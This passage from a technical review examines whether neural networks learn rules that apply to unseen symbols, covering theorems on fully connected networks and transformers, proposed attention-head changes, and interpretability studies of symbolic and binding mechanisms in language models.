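Suppose a fully connected network has one input unit for each symbol at each position and trains only on strings of A and B. The proof compares this network with a copy in which the outgoing weights of the units for C and D in second position were swapped before training.

1. Both units are at zero in every training example, so the exchange makes no difference to how training proceeds.
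2. The starting weights of the two units are independent random draws from the same distribution, so the exchanged network is exactly as likely a starting point as the original.
3. After training, the exchanged network gives CD the answer that the original gives CC, and the other way round.

Averaged over random starts, the network's answers to CC and CD are therefore the same number, *a*. The right answers are +1 and −1, so the expected squared errors are at least (*a* − 1)² and (*a* + 1)². The larger error is therefore at least 1, which is also the error of a model that always answers 0. For other labels, the larger error is at least a quarter of the squared difference between the two labels.

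The theorem holds for any depth, any number of training steps and any amount of data. It covers the common training methods, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam. It assumes that the initial weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, that the templates contain only wildcards and do not all have the same label, and that there are at least as many unseen symbols as positions. If the templates also contained ordinary symbols, a network might use those symbols to tell the templates apart.

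A particular network will usually give CC and CD different answers, but the difference is due to chance and is as likely to favor the wrong answer as the right one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that suitable weights exist, since fully connected networks can approximate any reasonable function, but they prove that training does not find them.

The argument requires exchanging C and D at only one position. If each symbol has a single random vector used at both positions, the exchange turns CC into DD, never into CD, and the argument fails. It therefore doesn't apply to the fully connected networks that learned equality from random vectors.

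For those networks, by contrast, Tong and Pehlevan proved that error on new symbols approaches zero as the number of training symbols grows, if the network is infinitely wide and its hidden layer barely changes during training. They also estimate that a few symbols are enough when the hidden layer changes a lot, but this estimate has weaker theoretical support. The proved part of that argument assumes squared activations, fixed output weights and unlimited training symbols, and the accuracy formula relies on an approximation.

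Boix-Adserà and colleagues present their theorem as support for Marcus's criticism of neural networks. It supports the criticism for networks with separate units for each symbol and position, the case Marcus analysed, but it does not cover fully connected networks in general.

### The proof that wide transformers succeed

The transformer in the second proof has one layer of attention followed by a fully connected layer. Training changes only the last set of weights, and the others keep their random starting values. The proof lets the number of attention heads and units grow without limit. Under these conditions, the model's answer depends only on the training labels and on how similar the new string is to each training string. The similarity K(*x*, *x*′) is the inner product of the activity that the two strings produce just before the last layer.

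Suppose that strings with no symbol in common have these similarities:

| New string | To training strings of the form αα | To training strings of the form αβ |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 1 |
| CD | 1 | 2 |

Let *u* be the total weight that training gives to the αα strings and *v* the total weight it gives to the αβ strings. The right answers require 3*u* + *v* = 1 and *u* + 2*v* = −1, which *u* = 0.6 and *v* = −0.8 satisfy. The same weights work for EE, EF and every other new pair. In a fully connected network, the similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. With new symbols that number is always zero, so the similarity is the same in all four cells, say 1, and *u* + *v* would have to equal both 1 and −1. In general, the table of similarities between templates must be an invertible matrix. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that it almost always is for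 their transformer.

The transformer's advantage comes from the matrix of token matches. If the rows of X are the one-hot vectors of the symbols in a string, then XX<sup>T</sup> has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol:

| | CC | CD |
|---|---|---|
| First row of XX<sup>T</sup> | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second row of XX<sup>T</sup> | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The matrix for CC is the same as for AA or EE. It is like CoRelNet's relation matrix, but with a perfect encoder and no softmax.

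In a transformer with random weights, activity depends on whether two symbols match. Suppose the vectors for C and D are perpendicular and have length 1, and a head divides its attention evenly. For CC, the head returns half of C plus half of C, which has length 1, and for CD it returns half of C plus half of D, which has length about 0.71. The next layer can respond to this difference in length whichever symbols are involved. In the fully connected network, by contrast, CC and CD each switch on two input units, so the inputs have the same length. Templates such as αβα and αββ contain the same number of matches, so a transformer needs position information to tell them apart.

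The theorem states that with *n* training examples

|*f*(*x*) − label(*z*)| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−*cn*). The first term falls as the number of examples grows. The second falls as the substitutions become more diverse. To find ρ, take the symbol that is most likely to appear among the substitutions in any one template, and divide 1 by its probability. If two wildcards take their symbols evenly from an alphabet of 10, each symbol appears with probability 1/5 and ρ is 5. With 1,000 symbols, ρ is 500.

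Going from 10 symbols to 1,000 makes the second term ten times smaller, from 0.45C to 0.045C. Drawing more examples from the same 10 symbols does not change it. This agrees with the picture tasks, where the transformer did poorly with five training characters and well with more. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that a transformer trained on few symbols must fail. The constants C and *c* depend on the task, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues do not compute how many examples a given task needs.

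The proof also requires that no string match two templates, that every string end in a fixed marker, and that the fully connected layer use a cosine as its activation function. Boix-Adserà and colleagues expect most other functions to work too.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained only the last layer of a real transformer, with 64 heads per layer, on ABA against ABB. It generalised to new symbols, but it needed more examples and more passes through them than a transformer with all its weights trained. Ordinary transformers therefore learn the task partly in ways that the proof leaves out. In most of these experiments the alphabet had as many symbols as there were training examples, so the results do not separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more symbols. The researchers also chose when to stop training by testing on another set of unseen symbols, which favours models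 that generalise only for part of training.

### Copying an unseen symbol

In the tasks above, the answer is a number. A language model has to answer with a token, which is harder if the token is new. The simplest such task has the template α with the label α. After training on A → A, B → B and C → C, the model receives D and should answer D.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied a model with attention only, which uses the same vector *e* for a token as input and as output. With a single token in the string, attention has nothing to choose between, and the score for answering *j* to input *i* is

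score = *e*<sub>j</sub> · M*e*<sub>i</sub>

where M is the sum over all heads of the matrices that turn an input into an output. At the start of training, the useful change to M is roughly proportional to

*e*<sub>A</sub>*e*<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup> + *e*<sub>B</sub>*e*<sub>B</sub><sup>T</sup> + *e*<sub>C</sub>*e*<sub>C</sub><sup>T</sup>

This raises the score for answering A to A by about 1 unit. The score for answering D to D rises only by

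(*e*<sub>A</sub> · *e*<sub>D</sub>)² + (*e*<sub>B</sub> · *e*<sub>D</sub>)² + (*e*<sub>C</sub> · *e*<sub>D</sub>)²

Random vectors of *d* numbers are nearly perpendicular, and each of these squares is about 1/*d* on average. The rise is therefore about 0.03 when *d* is 100 and 0.0003 when *d* is 10,000. A larger embedding keeps tokens further apart, so less of what the model learns about one token carries over to another. In the experiments, too, transformers got worse at copying unseen symbols as the embedding grew.

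The proof covers only the very start of training and does not rule out later improvement. It shows that, for a fixed number of tokens, the initial rate at which the error on the unseen token falls goes to zero as *d* grows. The same arithmetic suggests that many training tokens would help, because a sum over far more tokens than dimensions is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which copies any vector.

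### Two extra parameters per attention head

Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose two changes to the attention head, each adding one trainable number. In the table, the rows of X are now the tokens' vectors, S contains the attention weights after the softmax, and I is the identity matrix.

| | Standard head | Modified head | What the change adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | XW<sub>K</sub>W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>X<sup>T</sup> | X(W<sub>K</sub>W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup> + *a*I)X<sup>T</sup> | *a*XX<sup>T</sup> |
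| Output | SXW<sub>V</sub>W<sub>O</sub><sup>T</sup> | SX(W<sub>V</sub>W<sub>O</sub><sup>T</sup> + *b*I) | *b*SX |

The first change adds the plain inner product of every pair of tokens to the scores, so the head can find matches without learning how. Kerg and colleagues had found that networks generalised worse when they had to learn the comparison. This change keeps the learned comparison alongside the plain one.

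The second change passes on the vectors of the tokens the head attends to. In the copying task, it adds *b*(*e*<sub>j</sub> · *e*<sub>i</sub>) to the score. The model can learn to raise *b* from A, B and C alone, which raises the score for answering D when given D just as much. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that with this change the error on the unseen token falls from the start of training, however large the embedding.

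In their experiments, the modified transformers needed about a tenth as much data on several template tasks. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, from random weights on Wikipedia text. The changes added 288 parameters and lowered perplexity from 64.00 to 60.46 on Wikitext-2 (5.5 per cent) and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger Wikitext-103 (2.6 per cent). These reductions are large for so few added parameters, but they do not show that the model got better at applying rules to new words.

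Ordinary training can produce something similar to the first change. GPT-2 learned to tell ABA from ABB better when pretrained on text than when it started from random weights. In some heads of the pretrained model, the matrix W<sub>K</sub>W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup> had unusually large numbers on its diagonal, as if it contained a term *a*I. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that these heads may explain the advantage, but they did not test this by removing the heads.

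*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) tested the changes separately in one-layer transformers with only the last layer trained, setting *a* and *b* to either 0 or 100. For classifying ABA against ABB, *a* had most of the effect. For naming the majority symbol in a string of three, which requires copying, *b* mattered more, especially with few examples. Using both worked best overall. These results would be expected if *a* helps find matches and *b* helps produce the answer.

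### Several unseen symbols at once

The copying theorem concerns one unseen token. With several, the tendency of unseen tokens' vectors to become alike matters too. *To See the Unseen* contains a proof of this tendency for the output vectors. If neither token *i* nor token *j* is ever a correct answer in training, then one training step changes the distance between their vectors by at most the factor

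1 − λη + η*r*²*p*

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), *r* is the maximum length of the vector that enters the last layer, and *p* is the highest probability the model gives either token on the training data. As the model learns that neither token is ever right, *p* approaches zero. Once *r*²*p* is smaller than λ, the factor is below 1 and the two vectors move closer together at every step.

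This undermines both extra parameters. If D and E have nearly the same vector, *a*XX<sup>T</sup> registers a match between them, and *b*SX copies a vector that fits both equally well.

*To See the Unseen* tested ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" The models had to write out their reasoning, which meant producing the names themselves. They trained on between 150 and 9,600 names, and another 100 tokens were kept for testing. The standard transformer failed if a problem contained even one unseen name. A version with extra attention heads for copying, based on the *b*I change, could handle one unseen name if it had trained on enough others, but it failed when all the names were new, however many it had trained on.

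Keeping the token vectors at their random starting values solved the problem even without the copying heads, although adding the heads raised accuracy or reduced the number of names needed. So a transformer of ordinary size can learn to write unseen symbols, which the copying theorem might seem to rule out. Resetting the vectors every 100 steps also worked if there were enough names or the model had copying heads. Neither method suits a general language model, which benefits from learning what its tokens mean.

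The effect also occurs in Google's Gemma 3 models, whose vocabulary includes 99 unused tokens. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of these tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 for tokens in use. In the largest, it was 0.24, compared with 0.01. With further training on logic problems, the smallest model took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy when the names were unused tokens, but only about 500 when they were letters or adjectives.

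### Accidental overlaps between training examples

The transformer theorem summarizes the variety of the data with one number, ρ. Guan and Bradic show that this can be too crude. Their theory uses the same kind of transformer but applies to tasks where the model chooses between fixed labels, so it never has to produce a new symbol.

The proof starts from an ideal classifier whose training strings never share a symbol by accident. Real training strings sometimes do, and each collision moves the model's scores away from the ideal. In the task with αα and αβ and an alphabet of 10 symbols, two αα strings collide with a probability of 10 per cent, an αα and an αβ string with 20 per cent, and two αβ strings with 38 per cent. Models trained on two sets with the same ρ and the same number of shared symbols can still generalise differently if the collisions are spread evenly in one set and concentrated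 on a few strings in the other.

If the ideal classifier is right by a wider margin than the collisions can shift its score, the real one is right too. Guan and Bradic prove that this reasoning holds with probability at least

1 − *r* exp(−*np*<sub>min</sub>/8) − δ

where *r* is the number of templates and *p*<sub>min</sub> the frequency of the rarest. The middle term covers the risk that chance leaves some template with too few examples. For two equally common templates and 100 examples, it is only 0.4 per cent. The shift caused by collisions is therefore likely to be the greater obstacle.

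The theory also implies that all strings of one template get exactly the same score if none of their symbols occurred in training. So a model that is right about CC is also right about every other pair of identical unseen symbols. The scores would vary a little in a transformer of finite width, because each symbol has its own random vector.

### Whether exact generalisation requires removing entity-specific parameters

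*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) shows by construction that a transformer can carry out a symbolic rule. It specifies how a transformer can fill in a template from its prompt, for example by rewriting "p implies q" as "q or not p" for new symbols. The construction does not establish whether training leads transformers to work this way.

Rocha and colleagues argue that standard training cannot produce a rule that holds exactly for new entities if the answer depends on parameters fitted to each entity. One of their examples is the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. A model can store this rule by giving every person a vector, so that Alice's vector plus a "parent" vector is close to Bob's, and Bob's plus the same vector is close to Charlie's. The rule holds for any family, but the model has no fitted vectors for a new family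 of David, Eve and Frank, so it cannot do the same addition for them.

On this account, the ESBN can bind new entities because its designers kept entity vectors away from the controller. Removing entity-specific parameters is necessary for an exact rule but not sufficient. Rocha and colleagues cite GraIL, a network that predicts missing links between entities from the pattern of links around them, without using entity vectors. It works on new sets of entities, but it still scores each possible link with a fitted function, so its answers remain approximate. They add that small errors can grow when one fitted step feeds into another, so an error of 0.0001 may be too small to notice after one step but not after twenty.

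This argument rests on a definition and a set of cases, whereas the theorems above derive their conclusions from a model of training. The mathematical results still support part of the argument. In the proof for transformers, the token vectors are random and nothing in the model is fitted to a particular symbol. In *To See the Unseen*, fitting the vectors caused the problem, and freezing them removed it.

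Requiring exactness is harder to justify when the answer is one of a few labels. If the right answers are +1 and −1, a score of 0.9 is as good as a score of 1. In Guan and Bradic's theory, a positive margin gives the right label for every string of wholly unseen symbols. Rocha and colleagues reply to such cases that applying a cut-off to a fitted network is still an approximation. That is true of how the network computes its answer, but rounding to a label also removes small errors before they reach the next step.

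Fitted token vectors do not always prevent generalisation. One version of the model with copying heads had its vectors reset only during the first 10,000 steps of training. Afterwards, the vectors of the unseen tokens became nearly parallel again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The model still generalised well to unseen names, except when trained on the smallest set of names. Its attention was apparently sharp enough to use the small differences that remained.

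## Symbol-like mechanisms inside trained language models

Language models have become very good at working out a rule from a few examples in the prompt. ARC-AGI-2 tests this with visual puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

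Two models could get the same score by different methods, so a score is not enough to tell how a model found its answers. One model might represent the rule in terms of roles and apply it to whatever fills them, while another might combine fragments of many similar puzzles from its training. Models also usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so some of the work may happen in the text. Written reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, since *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI puzzles even without it.

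Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, therefore ask for evidence that a simple mechanism inside the model accompanies an ability, that changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and that one can predict the behaviour from the mechanism without knowing every weight. Most of the 137 abilities in a well-known catalogue have not had such a test. Rule learning is one of the few that have, though only in models whose weights anyone can download. These models are older and weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

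### One prompt in three stages

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They gave it the patterns from the infant experiment, filled with random tokens. Each prompt contained two complete examples and a third without its last item:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
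ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right answer is "ks". The model answered 95 per cent of 2,000 such prompts correctly, choosing from its whole vocabulary. The tokens had appeared in its training data, so only their use in this pattern was new. But they were chosen at random, so knowing which tokens usually go together could not help.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the problem in three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads.

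**Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, turn tokens into roles. At the second "iac", such a head compares the token with earlier ones and finds a match at the start of the line. It then retrieves only the position of the match, "first item in the line", and not the features of "iac" as an ordinary head would. This position serves as the role A. The Abstractor's relational cross-attention is designed to work the same way.

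**Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, predict the next role. At the final "^", where the model has to produce its answer, they attend to the last item of each complete line and retrieve the role stored there, which is A both times. The model now represents the next role, but not the next token.

**Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, turn the role back into a token. They find the token that fills role A in the last line, "ks", and copy it.

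This is indirection, as in the treasurer example, where someone can learn from two old cheques that the treasurer signs, then look up who the treasurer is this year. The generative version of the ESBN also retrieved in both directions, but its designers had built in the memory that allowed this.

### Swapping roles between prompts

The main evidence comes from activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to find out what that activity causes. Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same tokens have different roles:

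| Prompt | First line | Second line | Last line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| ABA, last line reversed | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The ABA and ABB prompts have the same answer, and their first two complete lines end in the same tokens, "iac" and "ptest". Only the tokens' roles differ. To find symbol abstraction heads, Yang and colleagues took a head's output at these two tokens in the ABB prompt and inserted it at the same positions in the ABA prompt. This should change nothing if the head represents only the token. But if it represents the token's role, the model should start to treat the ABA prompt as ABB and favour "ixe", the second item of the last line. Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, simply copying the answer from the ABB prompt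 couldn't explain this shift.

They measured the effect with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. Let *y* be the original answer ("ks") and *y*′ the answer predicted after patching ("ixe"). If *f* gives the logits in the original run and *f*\* those in the patched run, the patching score is

*s* = (*f*\*(*y*′) − *f*\*(*y*)) − (*f*(*y*′) − *f*(*y*))

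Suppose "ks" has a logit of 12 and "ixe" a logit of 9, and patching changes them to 11 and 10. The score is (10 − 11) − (9 − 12) = 2. The odds of "ks" over "ixe" have dropped from about 20:1 to about 2.7:1, but "ks" is still the model's answer.

Yang and colleagues identified symbolic induction heads by patching between the same pair of prompts at the final "^". For retrieval heads, they patched from the prompt with the reversed last line, where the rule is the same but the answer is a different token. As proposed, roles mattered in early layers at the ends of the complete lines and in middle layers at the final "^", and tokens mattered in later layers at the final "^".

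The highest single-head scores were about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. A score of 0.5 means that the odds of the predicted answer rose by a factor of only 1.65. Yang and colleagues call the heads "causally sufficient" because changing them shifts the answer in the predicted direction. This is a weak sense of the term, because they don't report the share of problems on which the model switches to the opposite rule's answer.

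Yang and colleagues used only 20 prompts for patching in the first version of their paper. In the revised version they used 200 and added a statistical test, because some of the model's 5,120 heads could score highly by chance. They randomly swapped the patched and unpatched results 5,000 times and kept only the heads whose real scores exceeded a threshold that even the best head would reach by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Fairly few heads passed.

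### Where the heads attend and what they represent

If the proposal is right, each group of heads should also attend to particular positions. Yang and colleagues averaged each group's attention over 1,378 prompts per rule, all of which the model had answered correctly. From the end of each complete line, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item in ABA and to the second in ABB. From the final "^", symbolic induction heads attended to the ends of the complete lines, and retrieval heads attended to the item that was about to be the answer. For the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, the pattern was clearer in the second line than in the first, as expected if the model had become more confident of the rule.

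Attention patterns show where a head gets its information, but not what information it passes on. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the heads' outputs across prompts. For each of 40 sets of tokens, they wrote four prompts that combined the two rules with the two possible orders of the last line. A head that represents roles should produce similar outputs whenever the role is the same, whatever the tokens, while one that represents tokens should do so whenever the token is the same. The table shows how strongly the actual similarities correlated with each prediction.

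| Output of | Correlation with role pattern | Correlation with token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

As the proposal predicts, roles dominate in the first two groups and tokens dominate in the last. But the outputs of symbol abstraction heads still depend partly on the tokens, so these heads do not pass on a pure role. Their keys also depart from the proposal. A head that finds matches by comparing tokens should have keys that mainly represent tokens, but the keys correlated more strongly with the role pattern (0.62) than with the token pattern (0.22).

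A role could still have a constant representation in one part of the output while other parts vary with the token. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the role from the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts made entirely of other tokens. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent for symbolic induction heads, so the outputs contain role information in a form that carries over to other tokens. This doesn't show whether the model uses that form, but the patching results suggest that it uses at least some of the role information.

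The role pattern was also weaker when the model made mistakes. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.63 on prompts the model answered correctly and 0.49 on those it got wrong. For symbol abstraction heads, the difference was smaller (0.52 against 0.47).

### Removing the heads

Yang and colleagues also disabled heads, starting with those that had the highest patching scores. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero, whichever of the three groups of heads they disabled. As controls, they disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, or heads chosen at random. In both cases, they had to disable nearly all the heads in the model to have the same effect.

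The controls show that removing a few dozen heads does not always make the model fail, but they do not show that the heads specialise in abstract rules. A head that the model also needs for other kinds of text would pass the same test.

### How the heads relate to known ones

Researchers had already found **induction heads** in transformers. These heads continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. They could not produce the right answer, "ks", to the example prompt, because the prompt ends in "^" and "ks" never follows a "^" in it.

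To test whether the same heads act as both symbolic and ordinary induction heads, Yang and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. They measured how much each head attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. Across all heads, this measure correlated only weakly with the patching score, at 0.11 (0.13 in the first version of the paper). Literal copying and role prediction therefore depend mostly on different heads.

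The result was very different for **function vectors**. Some heads produce these vectors from the examples in a prompt. Each vector represents the task, and adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model carry out the task. A head's contribution to function vectors had a correlation of 0.86 with its patching score for symbolic induction (0.82 in the first version). The two methods evidently pick out much the same heads, so for symbolic induction heads, Yang and colleagues had largely found a new description of a known part of the model. When they measured contributions to function vectors at the ends of the complete lines instead of at the final "^", the correlation was 0.47 with symbol abstraction heads and 0.06 with symbolic induction heads. They conclude that symbol abstraction heads start to form the function vector at each example, and symbolic induction heads combine the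 results.

This overlap makes it hard to tell whether the heads represent a task or a role. A function vector represents a task, such as "continue the ABA pattern", while a symbolic induction head is supposed to represent a role, such as "the next item fills role A". With only two rules and one missing item, task and role can't be distinguished, because the missing item fills role A in every ABA prompt and role B in every ABB prompt. Yang and colleagues describe their classifier in one place as decoding the rule and in another as decoding the variable. A task in which the same rule requires different roles at different points would distinguish the two.

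The task also doesn't separate a role from a position in the line, because A always comes first and B second. Yang and colleagues examined a related ambiguity, using four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB to study how symbolic induction heads find the right places in earlier lines. The heads' queries and keys fitted position within the line (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) better than the role of the preceding item (0.33 and 0.29). The heads seem to rely on every line having the same layout, so they might do worse on examples of varying length. Even so, a pointer to a position works for any token that occupies it.

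### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models, with ten examples per prompt, bringing the total to 13 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2 families, ranging from 124 million to 72 billion parameters. All except the GPT-2 models were nearly perfect at the task and had significant heads of all three kinds in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. The circuit and the ability thus occurred together, but GPT-2 is also older and smaller than the other models and differs in other ways.

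Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two harder tasks. In one, the model had to continue letter strings, for example by changing "i j k" to "i j l" (the last letter moves forward) or "j k l" to "i k l" (the first letter moves back). It solved 99.2 per cent of the forward problems and 82.0 per cent of the backward ones. In the other task, it had to find an antonym or a synonym. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model ranked it above the answer for the other relation, and the model was correct on 88.4 per cent of antonyms and 77.0 per cent of synonyms. They again found the three kinds of heads, in early, middle and late layers.

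The individual heads often differed, however. The table gives the correlations between the heads' scores on the two versions of each task.

| Heads | ABA and ABB | Letters forward and back | Antonyms and synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The symbolic induction heads that mattered for antonyms tended not to be the ones that mattered for synonyms. Retrieval heads' scores on ABA/ABB and on the word task were slightly negatively correlated (−0.10). So the model uses a similar sequence of steps in several tasks, carried out partly by different heads, rather than one general mechanism that processes symbols for every task.

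These tasks also need a step beyond the three stages because the answer is not in the prompt. To get "l" from "k", the model has to change the letter after finding it. In the letter task, the fully connected layers had their main effect after the retrieval heads appeared. Yang and colleagues infer that the model first retrieves a letter and then uses these layers to shift it forward or back in the alphabet.

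Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* is the closest thing to a replication. It traces the same three stages in three model families while varying the number of examples. The circuit was already detectable and functional well before the models became accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one and ten examples. Copying activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one example, and from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with none. Because Wessel measured accuracy, these results show more directly than the patching scores that the activity can change a model's answer. In another version of the study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, patches at the symbolic induction stage also worked between prompts with no tokens in common.

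Without examples, a model cannot determine whether the pattern is ABA or ABB. In Wessel's tests, function vectors could supply this information and raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent if the retrieval stage was intact. Wessel concludes that the circuit is already in the weights and that the examples only provide its input. If so, a prompt with two examples selects among rules the model can already apply rather than teaching it to handle roles.

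Some researchers have looked for similar mechanisms in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Assouel and colleagues did so in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025). Cui and colleagues studied how such models bind variables in space in *The dual mechanisms of spatial variable binding in vision-language models* (2026).

### Binding identifiers

Retrieval heads can find "ks" from the role A only if the model has linked the two. Yang and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the model links them through a mechanism Feng and Steinhardt described in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023).

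Feng and Steinhardt used short texts that place each person in the capital of some country, for example Alice in that of France and Bob in that of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, a model must keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it marks the members of each pair with a shared identifier, much as a cloakroom puts the same number on a coat and on its owner's ticket. If *e* is a name, *a* a country and *k* the number of the pair, the model's activity at the two words is

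activity at name = *f*<sub>E</sub>(*e*) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(*k*)

activity at country = *f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(*k*)

The *f* vectors represent the words. The *b* vectors are the binding identifiers, which depend only on the pair's number. When someone asks about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same identifier as Bob.

They tested this in LLaMA-30B, mainly with two pairs per text. First, they replaced the activity at "France" with the activity at the first country of another text, such as "Norway". As predicted, the model then linked Alice to the new country and left Bob's unchanged. Next, they altered the signals that encode each token's position, so that the two names effectively swapped positions. The model's answers hardly changed, although they should have switched if it matched names and countries by their positions in the text.

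The most direct test changed the identifiers without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers by subtracting the activity at the first country from the activity at the second and averaging over many texts, so that activity specific to particular countries cancelled out. They did the same for names. They then added each difference to the activity at the first item and subtracted it from the activity at the second, which should swap the identifiers. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

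| Identifiers exchanged | Question about first name | Question about second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the identifiers of either the countries or the names reversed the pairs, and swapping both restored them. Using random vectors instead of the estimated differences left 97 to 100 per cent of answers unchanged. Swapping identifiers had far larger effects than intervening on single heads in the ABA task, because it changes the whole activity at a word instead of the output of one head.

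Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and identifiers from one task also worked in other tasks. In one question-answering task, however, the model linked the items directly, without identifiers.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that models retrieve pairs only partly by numbering them. Numbering works well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models also use a lexical mechanism, which searches for the word that the answer is bound to, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments could not have revealed this weakness because they used texts with only two pairs, which have no middle. The result also matters for the comparison with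 symbols, because a search for a particular word depends on the entity, while a numbered identifier does not.

### Names and symbols in a family tree

Binding identifiers keep pairs apart, but many problems require a model to combine several relations. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models two statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and asked what followed from them, such as who Carol's grandmother is. They tested 11 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 600 million to 70 billion parameters. The 14 kinds of problem covered family trees, orderings such as age, interactions with a positive or negative sign, and equivalence. The prompts contained no worked examples. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could draw the inferences, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

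Qin and colleagues then combined internal activity from different prompts, building on Feng and Steinhardt's method. From a second text, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona", they copied the activity at the first "Eve" and used it to replace the activity at the first "Beth" in the original text. If the model stores a relation as a property of the person, the copied activity should include "has mother Daisy". If it binds names to an abstract structure, Eve should take Beth's place as Alice's daughter.

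The models treated Alice as Eve's mother. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and as Alice's granddaughter, which is more surprising. The second statement still said "Beth has daughter Carol", so a model that had merely read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol" would have found no connection between Eve and Carol. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model represents three abstract symbols, one for each person, and the relations between them:

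△ → □ → ○

The middle symbol stands for the same person in both statements. After the change, Eve's name is bound to that symbol in one place and Beth's in another, but the model can still follow the chain from △ to ○.

The names combine with these symbols by addition, as in Feng and Steinhardt's formulas. Qin and colleagues recorded a model's activity for the same name in two different roles and subtracted one recording from the other, which left only the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to the activity for one person in a new text and subtracted it from the activity for another, most models answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

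Qin and colleagues also tested whether models work out indirect relations while reading or only when asked. In a text where Carol was Alice's granddaughter, they replaced the activity from the second statement's relation onwards with activity from "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", where Carol is Alice's sister. If the model had already worked out Carol's place in the family, the copied activity should have changed its answer to "sister". In most cases it still answered "granddaughter", so it had apparently stored the two links separately and combined them when asked. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, by contrast, updates its position with every step. In some conditions, mainly with family trees, the language models' answers shifted towards "sister", and Qin and colleagues do not know why.

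To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model of this kind has to go from Beth's name to her symbol, then to her mother's symbol, and then to her mother's name. This order resembles the three stages that Yang and colleagues found, except that the model searches the family tree instead of predicting the next role. Qin and colleagues tested the order by removing information about names from parts of the keys and values that the model stores for attention. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the first half of this memory and the values of the second half, but they failed with the opposite arrangement. Because keys determine what a search finds and values determine what it returns, the model seems to search by name first and return a name last.

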